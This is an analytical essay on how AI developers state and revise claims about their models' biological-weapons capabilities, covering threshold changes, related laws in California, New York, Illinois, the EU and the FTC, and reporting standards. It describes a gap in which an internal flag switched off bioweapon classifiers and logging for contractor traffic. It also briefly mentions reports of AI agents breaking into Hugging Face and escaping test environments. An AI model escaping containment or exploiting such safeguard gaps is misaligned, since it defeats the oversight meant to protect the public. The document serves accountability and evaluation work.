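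Within four months, Anthropic went from saying its best model gave well-resourced actors no uplift on novel weapons to saying it could give them significant uplift. The formal verdict was the same both times, so a reader who followed only the verdicts would have missed the most important change in the series.

Anthropic's actions reflected the change better, because it launched Fable 5 with strict biology classifiers. It also warned that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

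The last two verdicts are somewhat firmer in tone, although the models are newer. "With some uncertainty" expresses less doubt than "much less clear". Anthropic may have gained confidence from better tests, or it may have chosen different words. The time Mythos 5.2 saved expert teams does not suggest that the models had become less useful.

### Whether old and new verdicts are comparable

Anthropic rewrote the threshold on 26 May 2026, between the launches of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The earlier wording is in the February risk report, and the current wording is in the July version of the policy.

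| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Possible harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
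| Compared with | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic said on its policy page that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the Opus 4.8 card, published two days later, it called the change a clarification. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that "revision" was the correct word. He called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass, because help of any other kind no longer counts. He also did not accept that a shortage of leading specialists is the only obstacle to a novel weapon.

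He is right that the model must now replace the specialist a team lacks. Making a team faster and more likely to succeed is significant help, but it falls short of that. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 nearly meets the February wording but clearly does not meet the new one on this point.

"Strictly harder" is not quite accurate, however, because the threshold now requires less harm. In February a weapon had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas now comparable damage is enough. This change would matter for a model that could replace a leading specialist for weapons of roughly pandemic scale but not for more damaging ones. For the models of 2026, the stricter condition has probably mattered more, since it is the one Anthropic says Mythos 5 did not meet.

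The new threshold has one harder condition and one easier one, so a model that falls below one threshold may not fall below the other. The six verdicts in the series therefore can't be used to measure how capability has changed. If the new threshold were harder in every respect, a model too weak to meet the February threshold would also be too weak to meet the June one. Even then, Mythos 5 could be below the June threshold and above the February one.

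The evidence is still comparable wherever Anthropic ran the same test in the same way. Anthropic could also have judged Mythos 5 under each wording, which would have taken little extra testing and shown whether the model or the definition accounted for the unchanged verdict.

Anthropic had good reasons to replace the earlier wording. "Significantly help" has no clear limit, and in the February report the company admitted that it had not yet worked out which kinds of help mattered most. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic changed the rule shortly before having to apply it to its strongest model yet.

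Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers should need much stronger grounds to relax a rule when a decision under it is pending. He also says he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to find a way round a threshold when the model that crossed it seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5 despite the favourable verdict, which fits the second expectation.

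### The changed risk rating

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. As in February, it rated the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty, but its reasons had changed. The February rating rested on the models' "limited capabilities", and Anthropic had not yet applied its strongest safeguards to this threat. By August, it thought some of its models could help well-resourced teams, and it had added classifiers to prevent most users from getting that help.

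The rating for known weapons rose from very low to low, and Anthropic also applied the new rating to February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) explains how the gap in the safeguards arose. Anthropic pays outside workers to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, this traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the classifiers and the logging that would have brought the conversations to a reviewer's attention. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access without the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

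Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. According to Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

The February report had given a very different picture. Anthropic listed a life-sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers and a product for people with American security clearances. It wrote that other exemptions applied to "a few hundred total users". In a footnote, it said that it expected periods with the classifiers down to be rare, and that any such period would be somewhat worse than one in which a powerful jailbreak was available.

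The episode shows a weakness in the argument developers adopted in 2025, that safeguards contain a model's dual-use abilities. One wrong setting can suddenly make that claim false, and here it was false for nearly a year without anyone at the company noticing. Capability tests could not have revealed the problem, because testers normally switch the safeguards off. A correct finding that a fixed model lacks an ability is more durable, since it holds unless someone adapts the model or gives it better tools.

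Anthropic's policy helped bring the gap to light. It requires the company to describe in each risk report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards described in the previous one, and to explain what this means for the level of risk. Anthropic closed the gap in April, but the public learned of it four months later. In the meantime, Anthropic had dropped the word "very" in the Mythos 5 card, calling the risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible". It referred readers to its latest risk report for the reasons, even though it had rated the risk very low there.

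Terms such as "very low" and "low" have no fixed numerical meaning. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic cited estimates for a novel-weapons catastrophe ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. He thought even 1 in 50 was too low, and added that it would be reason enough to treat the risk as extremely important. Without a numerical scale, a reader can tell that a change from "very low" to "low" means a higher estimate of risk, but not how much higher.

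### California's rule on misleading statements

Anthropic corrected its February rating under its own policy. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has also covered such statements. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

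The central rule, section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

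An exception covers any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely believed its model gave no appreciable lift would still need reasonable grounds for saying so. A court might ask whether the developer ran suitable tests and whether it ignored contrary results. The exception would probably cover an honest mistake based on careful work.

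The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include those in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. The definition excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model".

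Under the last condition, a model's output does not count if a textbook or website already contains the information, but this exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. A claim that a model adds nothing to what other AI models offer would therefore not take the information outside the act, even if it is true.

The claim that a model "adds no biological risk" is almost certainly a statement about catastrophic risk, but the claim that it "scores level with its predecessor in virology" might not be. A statement can also mislead by omission. The act has no formula for deciding when a summary omits too much from a longer document, so a court would have to judge that from the context.

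SB 53 also requires a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. If a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's CB-2 definition is also part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it keeps for regulatory purposes, so a change like the one in May could fall under this rule. Whether the change was a revision or a clarification would then have legal consequences. The act has no general requirement to update a model's report when new evidence appears.

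### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that large developers can already register with the state. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required. That rule is narrower than California's, because a careless but sincere claim would not break it. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's SB 53, so the law that takes effect in January may not match the June 2025 wording.

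Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records might catch a problem like Anthropic's classifier gap, which no reader could have found from the published documents.

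### The European duty to update

European Union rules come closest to requiring developers to revise their statements. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

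Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. Such grounds could include further training, new tools, a serious incident or a discovery that undermines the original tests. They must normally send an update at least every six months for their most capable models. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the report has changed.

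These reports must give the reason for a change, whereas many entries in the published system cards only show that a figure or sentence is different. But the reports go to the AI Office, not the public, and signatories have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Under the code, a comparative claim can also exempt a signatory from independent outside evaluation of a risk. The claim must be that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.

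This resembles Anthropic's practice of omitting human trials for models that do not advance its frontier, and it has the same weakness. The code gives no figure for "negligible" or "materially", so a developer with an imprecise test can decide in its own favour.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

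### Deceptive claims and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal law specifically on claims about AI and weapons, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about any product. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under the agency's long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions.

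The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, the company must have that proof. If a release post cites rigorous testing to support a safety claim, the FTC could therefore ask what the company had tested.

Such a case would face obstacles. The law on deception concerns people deciding whether to buy or use a product, and most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the product. The FTC would have to show that a statement about weapons mattered to buyers or users, which is easier to imagine for a hospital or government department choosing a supplier than for someone who wants help with an essay. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although it can order the company to stop and seek penalties if it disobeys.

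The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as it looks for possible violations of consumer protection law, and has reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News (October 2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The request for documents on safeguards could cover biological classifiers, but neither the subpoenas nor the demand for testimony is a finding that anyone broke the law.

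### The position on 5 December 2026

| Law | Status | Main bearing on a capability claim |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Requires independent audits of large developers |
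| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Signatories must keep model reports up to date |
| FTC Act, section 5 | In force | Bans deceptive claims in commerce |

No publicly reported case appears to have depended on a developer's claim about biological capability. The recent actions against AI companies concern other harms. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped from test environments.

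The closest parallel is the suits that eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. The suits could show how courts treat a developer's general assurances of safety, but a judge in a case about biological capability would also have to decide what a virology score or the lack of a human trial proves.

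## How to word a comparative claim so that it can be checked

Many claims about biological capability are hard to check only because the developer left out facts it already had, such as how many questions a test contained or what score it would have considered concerning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard that lists these facts. A developer that follows it gives readers most of what they need to judge a test, but could still summarize the result in a vague phrase.

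### The STREAM criteria

STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors, who include staff of METR, SecureBio, the research group GovAI and Stanford University, built on an earlier checklist by Righetti and took comments from 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies. Three of the eight later applied the standard in the October 2025 audit.

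The first version has 28 criteria, all for benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark.

| Group | What the developer reports | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The threat and kind of attacker, the scores that would rule an ability in or out, a sample question | Whether the test bears on the danger in the claim |
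| Construction and grading (9) | Number and format of questions, origin of the answer key, how graders worked and how far they agreed | Whether the score is reliable |
| Elicitation (3) | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | Whether refusals or weak effort lowered the score |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be chance |
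| Baseline (5) | Who the human participants were, how they scored, their time and incentives, or another comparison | Whether the comparison is fair |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have overturned it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows |

Most criteria have a minimum and a fuller form. For example, a developer gets half credit for a confidence interval and full credit if it also gives the number of runs. All of this information has to be in the developer's own document, so human scores that appear only in the academic paper that introduced the test earn no credit.

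The criteria on what a score can rule out are especially useful for claims of no lift. In one of the paper's invented examples, a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has them and leads to further testing. In another example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance which five findings would concern it and that any three of them would raise the model's risk level. The institutes could then say whether the developer had kept to its rule.

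STREAM is less helpful for comparing models. McCaslin and colleagues recognise that gains can add up unnoticed across releases, which they call "ratcheting", and they generally prefer human scores as a baseline. But none of STREAM's criteria requires an equivalence margin or an interval for the difference between two models, and its guidance on uplift trials is only preliminary.

### What AEF-1 asks of outside evaluators

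When a developer cites an outside assessment, readers also need to know how independent the assessor was. An association of AI evaluators publishes a standard for this, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency, and that METR staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM. SecureBio reviewed its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1.

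Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including any ownership stake held by a competitor of the developer. It also states in a checklist whether any staff on the evaluation are working for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the word "simultaneously" leaves a large gap, because someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, which did not concern biology, the answer was "No" although an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer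 from using future access to influence an evaluator.

An evaluator can easily close the first gap by adding a sentence about recent jobs, consulting and current offers. Closing the second depends on the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after unflattering findings. It also asks companies to give evaluators working inside them the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

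### Rewriting "no appreciable lift"

Suppose a developer releases an invented model, Alder 3, and writes: "Alder 3 provides no appreciable lift in biology or chemistry."

The developer should first name the comparison model, as in "Alder 3 provides no appreciable lift in biology or chemistry over Alder 2, its predecessor and previously our strongest model." One comparison is enough here because Alder 2 was both the previous model in the product line and the company's strongest model. If the company had a stronger model with restricted access, it would need to report comparisons with both models.

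The claim also needs to specify the tasks and users. The developer gave both models 800 written questions about failed biology experiments. It tested no chemistry, so it has to drop the word "chemistry" from the claim. It also has to drop "lift", because nobody in this test worked with either model. Evaluators should still make clear whose use a test represents. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes this point about typical, specialist and malicious users. The claim becomes: "Alder 3 is not appreciably better than Alder 2 at answering written questions about failed biology experiments, such as a person with some laboratory training might ask."

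The developer then states which safeguards were in place during testing, for example "We ran both models without safeguards." SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra usefully specifies that the main scores describe "performance on questions the model answered", not the help that users could get with the product's safeguards on.

The developer can now replace "appreciably" with numbers. Alder 3 answered 416 questions correctly, or 52 per cent, and Alder 2 answered 408, or 51 per cent. Alder 3 was right on 60 questions that Alder 2 got wrong, and Alder 2 was right on 52 that Alder 3 got wrong. Pairing the results by question gives a 95 per cent interval of −1.6 to +3.6 points for the difference. The developer set an equivalence margin of 5 points before the test, so it can write: "The difference was 1 point (95 per cent interval −1.6 to +3.6), within the 5-point margin we set in advance."

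The developer then lists what it did not test. The list can't be complete, so it should cover what readers might otherwise assume was tested: "We did not test chemistry, long research projects or people using the model."

Finally, it gives the conditions for withdrawing the conclusion: "We will withdraw this conclusion if a repeat of the test no longer rules out a 5-point gain, or if a trial finds that people do better with Alder 3 than with Alder 2." An outside evaluator can check the first condition by repeating the test with better prompts.

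A release post has room for only part of this, and it should also include the model's absolute level:

> We treat Alder 3, like Alder 2, as able to help novices with known biological weapons, and we apply the same safeguards. Without those safeguards, Alder 3 answers questions on failed biology experiments about as well as Alder 2, previously our strongest model. Alder 3 scored 52 per cent and Alder 2 scored 51 per cent, and our test rules out a gain of 5 points or more with 95 per cent confidence. We did not test chemistry, long projects or people using the model. If later results no longer rule out that gain, we will correct this post.

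The system card can give the reasoning and enough detail for someone to repeat the work:

> We compared the release version of Alder 3 with Alder 2, its predecessor and previously our strongest model. Each answered the same 800 written questions once. We removed trained refusals, switched off all filters, gave both models web search and the same token limit, and spent two weeks developing prompts for each. Alder 3 scored 52 per cent and Alder 2 scored 51 per cent, a difference of 1 point (95 per cent interval −1.6 to +3.6, paired by question). Thirty specialists with internet access but no AI averaged 38 per cent, so we treat both models as able to help novices with known weapons. Before testing, we gave an outside evaluator our 5-point margin, which we chose because a larger gain would have led us to run a new trial with people. We conclude that Alder 3 is not meaningfully better than Alder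 2 at this task. We have low confidence that this holds for people working in a laboratory, because our only evidence is a written test. We did not test chemistry, long research projects or people using the model. Better prompts may raise both scores within six months, so we will repeat the test then. We will withdraw our conclusion if the interval reaches 5 points, or if a trial finds that people do better with Alder 3 than with Alder 2.

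The second version is about 220 words long, short enough for any system card. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers, they also found that a few sentences were enough for many of the STREAM criteria.

### Four results that need different wording

The same measured gap can justify different statements. In the first two rows of this table, Alder 3 leads by 1 point, but the test in the second row has only 200 questions. In the last two rows, it leads by 9 points.

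| Situation | Invented result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence shown | 800 questions, +1 point (−1.6 to +3.6) | "Alder 3 is not meaningfully better than Alder 2 on this test. We can rule out a gain of 5 points or more." |
| Difference not detected | 200 questions, +1 point (−4.2 to +6.2) | "We could not tell whether Alder 3 is better. The result fits anything from a 4-point fall to a 6-point gain." |
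| Gain found, but below a threshold | 800 questions, +9 points (+6.1 to +11.9), and 45 out of 100 on a research exercise where the threshold is 70 | "Alder 3 is better than Alder 2 by about 6 to 12 points. It scored 45 on our test for help with novel weapons, where our threshold is 70." |
| Gain found and contained by safeguards | The same 9-point gain, with 392 of 400 hazardous requests refused | "Without safeguards, Alder 3 is better than Alder 2 by about 6 to 12 points. With them, it refused 98 per cent of hazardous requests in our tests." |

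When a test fails to detect a difference, the developer still has to decide how to handle the uncertainty. The developer of Alder 3 could be as cautious as Anthropic was with Claude Opus 4 and write, "We are therefore applying the safeguards we would use if it were better."

When a model's score rises but stays below a threshold, the developer should report the gain first and then the distance to the threshold. A reader who learns only that Alder 3 is "below the threshold" can't tell whether its score is 45 or 69. Under STREAM, the developer would also estimate when a later model in the family might cross the threshold.

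When a developer says that safeguards contain the gain in capability, it is making one claim about the model and another about the product. To support the claim about the product, it should report how hard testers tried to get around the safeguards and how many users have access without them. Anthropic got the number of such users badly wrong in February 2026.

### Calibrated language and how readers understand it

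The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has spent decades trying to give words such as "likely" fixed meanings. Its 2010 guidance to authors has separate scales for likelihood and confidence. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66 per cent, "unlikely" at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good and how consistent the evidence is.

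Developers could use both scales. A likelihood term tied to a number would give a rating such as "very low" risk a definite meaning, and a confidence term would cover doubts that a statistical interval leaves out. The interval for Alder 3 reflects the limited number of questions but not the doubt about whether written questions are a good proxy for laboratory work, so the system card version adds "low confidence". The IPCC tells its authors to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and to explain why they are presenting them. Help with weapons would surely qualify as an area of major concern.

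Readers can misinterpret words even when they have been defined. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report expressed. The answers differed considerably from the official meanings, even when participants could look those meanings up. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). People generally read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range.

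If readers treat claims about AI in the same way, they will take a warning that a model has "very likely" crossed a threshold as closer to even odds than the developer meant, and they will find "very unlikely" less reassuring than intended. A glossary at the back of a system card probably won't fix this, so developers should put the number next to the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10 per cent)".

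### The costs of a more detailed claim

Publishing some details could help an attacker. Suppose the 800 questions cover eight topics, with 100 on each. An average gain of 1 point could come from a 15-point gain on one topic and a 1-point loss on each of the other seven. If the first topic is dangerous, the average hides the most important result. But publishing the breakdown shows attackers what to ask about.

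One answer is to publish a summary and have an independent party vouch for the rest, as the October 2025 audit allowed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a government institute for this role and want its statement included in the model report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute takes a similar position. The UK's counterpart, AISI, describes this as a case for combining maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Withholding test questions also helps keep them out of later models' training data.

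For Alder 3, an evaluator might publish the statement "We have seen the results for all eight topics, and no topic's score rose by more than 4 points." That would rule out the worrying pattern in the measured scores without naming a topic. But each topic has only 100 questions, so the results could not establish that the true gain on every topic was below 5 points.

The public still has to trust the reviewer. A published AEF-1 checklist helps, especially with the additions that Bak-Coleman's criticism suggests. A government institute has no product to sell, but it may want secrecy for its own reasons. The AI Evaluator Forum would let companies redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and public safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also accepts that outside assessors can confirm a developer's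 safety claims where appropriate.

A precise margin such as "5 points" may sound like a scientific constant when it is a judgement about risk. A developer that writes "appreciable" has also made a judgement about size, but readers can't see it. The developer can reduce the false precision by saying who chose the margin and why, and it could ask a panel of outside specialists to set it. Publishing the interval also lets readers apply their own margin. Someone who thinks a 3-point gain would matter can see that the upper limit of 3.6 does not rule it out.

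Most people won't read long caveats, and journalists may quote a single sentence. The release post should therefore be short, and each sentence should be accurate when quoted alone. In the Alder 3 post, the first sentence gives the absolute level, so a reader who stops there will not mistake "about as well as Alder 2" for "harmless". The details can go in the system card.

A developer could also test its wording before publication, much as Budescu and colleagues tested climate sentences. It could show a draft to a few hundred people and ask how much they think Alder 3 could help a novice. If many answer "not at all", the draft needs rewriting.
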